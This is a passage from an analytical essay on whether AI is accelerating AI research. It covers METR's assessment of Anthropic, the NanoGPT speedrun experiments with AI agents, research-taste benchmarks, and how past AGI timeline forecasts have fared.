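In exchange, Anthropic could remove anything non-public from the published version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would give other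 developers a roadmap for going faster. A list of what drove the speed-up would also have shown whether it came from a few deep ideas or many small ones, which forecasters of breakthroughs need to know.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, so one year has brought roughly the progress of the previous two. The result varies with the data and the method:

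| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, including unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest models | 1.7 |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from other labs included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 1.7 comes from Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) calls the figures in the third and fourth rows important limitations. METR has two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, in which case the true speed-up is smaller than 1.9, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

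METR also warns that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The bottom of the range, 1.1, would mean hardly any speed-up. Still, METR had no obvious wish to find one, since Zvi Mowshowitz reports that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration and found the result surprising.

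### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If that guess is right, AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). If breakthroughs also came 1.7 times as often, the illustrative three-year chance would rise from 43% to about 51%.

The 80% figure is for October 2026. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One possible cause is reasoning training, which Anthropic may have adopted later than OpenAI did. If so, part of the 1.9 is the delayed effect of an advance another lab had already made.

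Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls, users of its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. In a July 2026 piece in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa used a firmer number, Anthropic's report that contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. He argued that under standard economic assumptions this implies a more than twofold gain for individual researchers.

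A 12-fold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company can both be true. Suppose that half of a project's time is spent on work that AI speeds up 12-fold, and the other half on waiting for training runs that take as long as before. The project then takes 0.5/12 + 0.5, or about 54%, of its former time, a speed-up of only 1.8 times. Further gains in coding would barely help until the runs got shorter or researchers needed fewer of them.

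Employees told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers, though there were some signs that work done entirely by AI would soon matter more. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR cautioned that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. A transformer-scale idea would be such a contribution. AI could still help indirectly, since a researcher can now have an AI assistant build and test an odd idea in an afternoon, and may try more odd ideas as a result.

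METR saw no strong evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would halt progress within 12 months. It isn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considered it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

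### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. Every contestant uses eight H100 GPUs and the same web text. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

In April 2026 METR sorted the contributions by origin and by depth, meaning how far from obvious each idea was. It found that people had made training 33 times faster, with deep ideas appearing throughout. The early records mostly borrowed or adapted existing techniques from elsewhere, while later ones were increasingly inventions. METR later estimated that an invention took roughly eight times as much work for each 1% gain as a borrowed technique. That estimate leaves out the work of inventing the borrowed techniques, so the true gap is smaller.

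Because the hardware is fixed, a 33-fold gain in speed is also a 33-fold saving in compute, which is within the range of published estimates of the transformer's saving. The contestants got there in dozens of steps, and no single record since January 2025 has improved the time by more than 8%. But the contest has produced at least one idea that developers elsewhere have widely adopted: Muon, an optimizer, which is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training.

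METR then tested whether AI agents could do the same work alone. It defined an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a human achieve the same improvement. With less money than that, the agent is better value, and with more money the human is. The measurement had four steps:

1. Two leading contributors estimated how long their records had taken, and an AI judged the effort behind the others from the code. Both sources pointed to about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.
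2. Six AI models started from the record of March 2026, about 86 seconds, and worked for up to five days with 32 GPUs and as much as $10,000 each.
3. METR reran the agents' solutions many times, because training times vary by chance and a lucky run can look like progress.
4. It plotted the confirmed gains against the money spent and found where each curve crossed the human line.

The improvements from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The two best models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, gained about 1.5% and 1%, with expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. At the estimated rate, people would have gained about 4% for $10,000. The horizons depend heavily on that rate. If a 1% gain costs a human $1,000, they shrink to $120 and $160, and if it costs $10,000, they grow to $14,400 and $9,400.

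The kind of improvement matters more here than its size. The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to accept but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them new combinations of a few settings. Some of the changes were tricks to stop training as soon as the model reached the target loss. The maintainer's favourite was a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by examining how long each part of a training step took. This is useful engineering, but not a general advance.

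METR compares optimisation to picking apples to explain why running an agent twice does not double the gain. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks the apples there faster and more cheaply than a person, then runs out. If this is right, agents would speed up routine improvement a great deal but contribute almost no deep ideas.

Some of the test's limits favour the agents and others count against them. Experiments took 70 to 90% of the money, probably because METR's set-up was inefficient, though METR doubts that a better one would have raised the maximum gain. The agents also worked without people, and a person working with an agent may do better than either alone. The two best models in the test are now behind the newest ones.

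The speedrun's small size is less of a limitation than it seems. Eight H100s running for 86 seconds perform at most about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations. At that scale, on the curves Gundlach and colleagues measured, an LSTM would need tens of times as much compute to match a transformer. An agent that invented a comparable improvement would have broken the record by a wide margin. But neither agents nor people have found one in the speedrun, so the results don't show whether agents or people would do so first.

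### Choosing the right experiment

Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to pick promising problems, design informative experiments and interpret the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured experiment design and interpretation. The model under test only proposes experiments and draws conclusions. A separate AI, always Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it on one H100, with a limit of 40 GPU-hours. Human experts used the same coding AI under the same limits, so differences in programming skill could not affect the comparison.

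The eight tasks include curating pretraining data and training small language models. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some recently at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid them to study the relevant literature first. They used the best attempt on each task as the human standard, and compared how much GPU time the expert and the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert's best result took 40 hours of GPU time and a model matched it in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

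Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. In a lab where experiments are the bottleneck, a higher multiplier could matter more than faster coding because the lab would need fewer runs to get the same result.

Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the models' final scores with the experts', ignoring compute use. These scores have doubled about every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Models are therefore reaching expert-level results much more quickly, while the best result they can reach improves at the old pace. Final scores are probably the better guide to breakthroughs, since a breakthrough is by definition better than what the experts had.

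*TasteVal* also gives the model a problem to solve, so it doesn't test whether the model would have decided that recurrence was worth removing. It leaves out ideas that need months of work before they show a benefit, because its tasks are designed to give quick feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated that if their trend continued and held in real labs, the AI Futures Model's median date for superhuman AI would move from mid-2030 to late 2028. Given these limits, that shift is closer to an upper bound on what the result can justify than to a forecast.

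*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark with a similar name, tests the missing skill, judging which ideas deserve attention. Models had to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched the choices of experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for random guessing.

There are only 92 pairs, and safety research differs from designing new architectures. The scoring is also a problem for breakthroughs in particular, because a model gets credit for agreeing with experts and would lose points for spotting an excellent idea they had dismissed. In 2016, for example, a panel of translation researchers might well have preferred a better LSTM to the transformer.

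### Will pretraining follow mathematics?

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that AI could bring a step change by working on just one stage of research, the algorithms used in pretraining. In the OpenAI post that released the company's loss record, he wrote that the usual debate about AI replacing researchers at every stage overlooks this possibility. OpenAI's target for an AI researcher that can make progress on deep learning is March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

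Pachocki thinks deep learning could plausibly change as suddenly as mathematics did when an OpenAI model began solving open problems one after another. He notes that deep learning has "a long history of simple insights being missed for years". He wrote that the field could "conceivably" see a similar avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. This is a weak claim, and he gave no probability.

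The history of the transformer supports him on missed insights, since most groups that used self-attention earlier kept a recurrent network around it. An AI that had absorbed the whole literature and could try many combinations might have dropped the recurrence sooner. Mathematics has also produced results that resemble discoveries about algorithms. For example, the refutation of the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis was a faster algorithm.

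The analogy is weakest when it comes to checking results, as Pachocki partly acknowledges when he says that deep learning relies more on experimentation. Software can check a formal proof with little compute, but a new architecture has to be trained, and a good result on a small model may not carry over to a large one. Testing 1,000 designs at the size of the NanoGPT speedrun would take only about 190 hours of GPU time. But METR notes that a lab may have to spend millions of dollars on a pretraining method before it is clear how well it works on frontier models. At a million dollars each, testing the same 1,000 designs would cost a billion dollars.

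One leading speedrun contributor told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute", which suggests that small-scale research could gain a lot from an AI that produces many ideas. At full scale, compute limits how many ideas a lab can try, which favours an AI with good judgement over one that merely produces many ideas. The progress that Jaffe and Sherburn measured in choosing experiments would help a lab make better use of its compute, but would not remove that limit.

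Another way to look for an avalanche is to count publicly recorded discoveries over time. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR did this for cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had sped up discovery. Such counts are more informative than a collection of success stories, because labs rarely announce the problems their agents failed to solve. The counts would need updating to cover the October results, and they can include pretraining advances only if the labs publish them.

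OpenAI's account of 2026 gives limited support to the conjecture. Pachocki attributes the fall in pretraining loss more to long-term research and compute than to automation. He adds that AI has made "meaningful design contributions" to the most recent models, but doesn't say what they were.

This looks inconsistent with METR's guess that AI supplied about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, but Anthropic and OpenAI were measuring different things. Anthropic's index covers everything a finished model can do, including skills from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, where experiments are comparatively quick. OpenAI's loss measures only pretraining, where the decisive experiments are large and slow. The pretraining gains of 2026 may also come from projects that began before AI was much help. If AI is speeding up the quick experiments first, its effect on pretraining should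 appear later. Pachocki's avalanche is therefore still possible, but this evidence doesn't show that it is coming.

How agents search may matter as much as how many ideas they have. For a transformer, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 19% of the loss above the floor. Suppose a new design removed 24% but had 20% more loss above the floor than a transformer at 10¹⁸ FLOPs. It would overtake the transformer at about 10²¹ FLOPs and keep pulling ahead. An agent that accepts a change only when the loss falls, as in the speedrun, would discard this design at the first test. To find it, the agent would have to train every candidate at several sizes and compare the slopes. That would use far less compute than a frontier training run, but any forecast from those slopes to full scale would be as uncertain as the estimates of the transformer's own advantage.

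## How accurate have forecasts of this kind been?

Nobody can check a forecast that human-level AI needs two more breakthroughs until human-level AI exists, and even then people would have to agree on which advances to count. The forecasts that can be scored so far are mostly short-range ones about benchmarks, revenue and jobs. Their accuracy shows how well people judge the pace of AI, but it is only indirect evidence of whether people know what human-level AI still requires.

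### Eighteen months of predictions

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared his own and other people's forecasts with events. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He found that the general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. When they promised something within six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have done well.

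| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
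| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd forecast faster progress on FrontierMath than most. Models still passed his figure for the end of 2026 a year early, and came within three points of his figure for 2030 more than three years early.

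He gives two reasons for underestimating progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one, and the new rate continued. He also misread the early part of a steep curve. If a score goes from 2% to 4% and keeps doubling, it reaches 32% after three more steps, while a forecaster who adds two points each time expects 10%.

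The largest error was about original mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward each, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had put the chance of a solution at the Millennium level by December 2027 at 7%, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted this. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

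These misses are less independent than they look. If AI in general moves faster than people expect, forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue will all be wrong together, so the table is closer to one observation than to five. Todd was also right, like most forecasters, to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Another review found errors in the opposite direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most publicized predictions about AI. Of the five that had come due by September 2026, only the prediction of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was correct. The other four expected progress too soon. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code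 that year, and Sam Altman expected agents to join the workforce.

Five predictions are a small sample, and widely publicized predictions tend to be extreme, so these don't contradict Todd. People who estimated benchmark scores usually guessed too low, but those who predicted dramatic events usually expected them too soon.

### What researchers have expected since 2016

AI Impacts has run the same large survey of AI researchers four times. Its main question is when high-level machine intelligence will arrive, meaning that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The dates below are for a 50% chance of this and come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

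| Survey | 50% chance by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024, published September 2026 | 2042 | 18 |

The transformer and GPT-3 both appeared between the first two surveys, but the forecast date moved by only two years. The 2022 survey closed a few months before ChatGPT came out, and a year later researchers expected human-level AI 12 years sooner. A separate survey from 2019, two years after the transformer, fits the same pattern. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers contacted for the first time gave 2060, while people who had also answered in 2016 moved their date from 2062 to 2076. Most researchers apparently changed their minds when they saw a product, long after the advance behind it was published. If a design published last year is the next transformer, surveys probably don't reflect it yet.

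Part of the jump in 2023 may have come from a wider survey sample. That year AI Impacts began inviting people who had published in six leading venues, up from two, and the number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778.

The forecasts depend even more on how the question is worded than on the year it is asked. AI Impacts also asks when every occupation will be fully automatable, and the latest survey's answer was 2098, 56 years after its date for machines that can do every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. AI Impacts cannot fully explain the difference. Both dates are moving earlier (the one for occupations was 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023), but a forecaster can still cite these surveys in support of almost any decade of this century.

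AI Impacts randomly assigns survey respondents to one of two question formats. Some give a year for each of three probabilities, while others give a probability for each of three years. The survey uses both formats because answers change with the framing, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Analysts then fit a curve through each person's three points and combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement calls. The published median for the 2016 survey is 2061 in one analysis and 2058 in another.

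For the latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. It also thinks the sample underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, who have the best information, because those companies now publish less. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, calls the forecasts rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable.

The median date of 2042 is 16 years away, so it's too early to say whether it is wrong. In 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027, so they allowed for it arriving as early as next year. But their date for original mathematics already looks about 28 years too late.

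### Multiplying many steps

Ted Sanders and Ari Allyn-Feuer reached a far lower estimate in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% Likely* (2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They listed ten things that would all have to happen by 2043, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities.

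| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 for an hour of human-level work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a long delay | 90% |
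| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| A pandemic does not | 90% |
| A severe depression does not | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

Missing ideas account for little of this pessimism. If the first two steps were certain, the total probability would rise only to 1.7%. Someone could agree with Hassabis that one or two breakthroughs are missing, expect researchers to find them in time, and still reach an estimate close to Sanders and Allyn-Feuer's.

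The method multiplies the probabilities of all the steps, so a small doubt about each one greatly lowers the total. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, and ten steps at 80% give 11%. A forecaster who puts each step at 80% when the right figure is 90% will get a total about three times too low. The ten steps would have to average about 93% for the total to reach 50%.

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about even odds at each, and calculated a 2% chance that he would win. Trump won the nomination the next year. This does not refute the method, since 2% events sometimes happen, but Silver probably erred in treating the stages as independent. A candidate who survives the first three is evidently stronger than the forecaster thought, so his odds at the remaining stages should go up.

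Sanders and Allyn-Feuer conditioned each step on the ones before it, which is hard to do in practice because it means imagining a world very unlike the present one. If researchers had already invented AI that learned faster than people and cost less than a worker, investors would pay for chips, power stations and robots on a scale that their estimates of 46% and 60% may not reflect. A list of necessary steps also leaves out alternatives to those steps. For example, AI might do the work without ever learning from as little experience as a person does, because millions of copies can share what one learns in training.

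The software steps look much more likely than they did in 2023. Progress on cost is still uneven, though in the *TasteVal* experiments Claude Opus 5.5 did research tasks at about a thirtieth of the human experts' cost. Even if the first three steps had already succeeded, the probabilities for the other seven would multiply to only 10%, or 17% without the robot step. The chance of avoiding delay by regulation may have fallen, since some forecasters and company leaders are now calling for a deliberate slowdown. The 0.4% forecast can't be scored yet because its deadline is 17 years away. It looks much too low as a forecast of AI that matches people at cognitive work, but that is a lower bar than the one Sanders and Allyn-Feuer set.

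Forecasts with fewer steps have erred in the same direction. Ajeya Cotra's compute-based forecast of 2020 centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that the forecast's premises held up but its conclusion was about 20 years too late. One reason is that Cotra assumed the compute needed for a given result would halve every two to three years. Halving every two and a half years reduces the compute needed by a factor of 16 over a decade, while halving every eight months, as Ho and colleagues later estimated, reduces it by a factor of more than 30,000.

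### The AI Futures Project changes its mind twice

The AI Futures Project has publicly revised its forecasts more often than almost anyone. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI automating coding and then AI research during 2027. Marcus dismissed it as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, later said that at publication the authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

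The milestones changed along with the dates. The Automated Coder is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The Superhuman AI Researcher comes later, when the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Published | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Automated coding | 2027, as the most likely year |
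| December 2025 | Automated Coder | May 2031 in the model, late 2029 for Kokotajlo |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 for Kokotajlo |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Even odds before 2029 for Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027, for all the authors |

The December revision put superintelligence in July 2034, according to 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, an article on a Japanese technology site. The article attributes the later dates to limits on electricity, data centres and chips that the earlier model had neglected. Newspapers treated the revision as a retreat. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the "doom timeline" had slipped.

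Two months later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the 21 months from publication to January 2027 would take about 32, and the scenario's events for 2027 would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July 2026 the estimate was about 75%, which would put those events between August 2027 and late 2028. Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period. Its revenue forecast was too low, at $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year.

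In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his forecast date more than a year earlier, partly because of new data on the length of tasks AI can complete. Using that data, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, cut their estimates of how long this length takes to double from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. But Kokotajlo also lowered the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, a number no experiment determines, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, said it was unclear whether any finite task length would be enough, and turned to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

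The largest revision came on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), and was based mostly on METR's report on Anthropic. That report implies that AI alone was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even under Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the group's. All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

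Several simple extrapolations in the same post give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Using only the runs of the post's own model that matched the 1.7 speed-up, the median fell to February 2027, and requiring the runs to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 made it later again. The starting figure is also uncertain. At the low end of METR's range, an overall speed-up of 1.3, AI's own contribution would be only 1.24.

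In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little under a 50% chance. He also thinks that many people were catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. That criticism is fair, but a forecaster who had believed every company statement since 2025 would have made several of the predictions that the Ledger records as misses.

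The group's preferred year went from 2027 to about 2030 and back in 19 months. These changes suggest that even people who publish their assumptions and follow the subject full-time can be wrong by several years in either direction. The return to 2027 doesn't show that the first forecast was right, because the group now gives different reasons and is forecasting a different milestone.

### Can anyone check the number of breakthroughs?

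A forecast that AGI needs one or two more breakthroughs can be checked only once, whereas weather forecasters learn how reliable they are by making a prediction every day. Hassabis has lowered his count since December 2025, which could mean that the field made progress or that his first guess was too high.

Some narrower claims can be checked, and they have been wrong in both directions. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts for that year, includes a rare one that names both a particular breakthrough and a deadline. The forecast was that research on models that update themselves while they read would, within six months, produce a small model as good as GPT-4 with practically no limit on its context. The review marks this forecast false.

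Predictions that AI will fail at a task have been no more accurate. One of the ten predictions reviewed in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) was that during the year no AI would play Pokémon, or a game of similar difficulty, as well as a typical ten-year-old without special training. Claude Opus 4.7 finished one Pokémon game in May 2026 after months of play, and the newer Claude Fable finished another in June in about 50 hours. Long games need memory and planning, both of which are on Hassabis's list of gaps. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from new ideas inside Anthropic, so the result is clearer evidence against the forecast than against the need for a breakthrough.

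Surveys that directly ask about breakthroughs give answers that are hard to interpret. The news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough and 26.2% thought they might be. But 22.3% said AGI already existed, so at least three people must have thought it had arrived without being sure that current methods could produce it. With a sample this small, the 52.4% could be ten points off even if Cybernews had chosen the researchers at random.

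### Who gains from which forecast

People who sell scaling benefit when investors expect existing methods to produce AGI soon, while those who run companies built on an alternative, such as Ilya Sutskever at Safe Superintelligence and Yann LeCun at AMI Labs, benefit when investors expect those methods to stop producing progress. Altman's retreat from his early confidence about AGI is more believable than his original claim because it went against his commercial interest.

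AI company leaders have a financial interest in scaling, and their forecasts show the expected bias. All three settled predictions by Musk, Amodei and Altman on the Ledger gave dates that were too early. But by Todd's scoring, company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, while superforecasters, who have little money at stake, were the furthest off. Company leaders see models months before anyone else, and over the past 18 months that early access did more for accuracy than neutrality did.

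The advantage is smaller when predicting how many breakthroughs are needed. A chief executive knows what the next model can do, but not whether progress will stall with the one after it. Founders of rival approaches tend to describe what is missing without giving a date, so there is almost nothing to score. Marcus is worth listening to as a sceptic, but his "pure fantasy" remark about mathematics was as wrong as anything on the Ledger.

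The AI Futures Project does advocacy as well as forecasting. Its November update calls for companies to pause or slow down frontier development, and a short timeline makes that case more urgent. To its credit, in December 2025 the group moved its forecast dates later, even though this weakened its argument and drew mocking headlines.

Secrecy makes it harder to correct for all these interests. For example, OpenAI long kept its loss record private, and Anthropic made cuts to METR's report. An outside forecaster has to choose between outdated public data and statements from people with something to sell.
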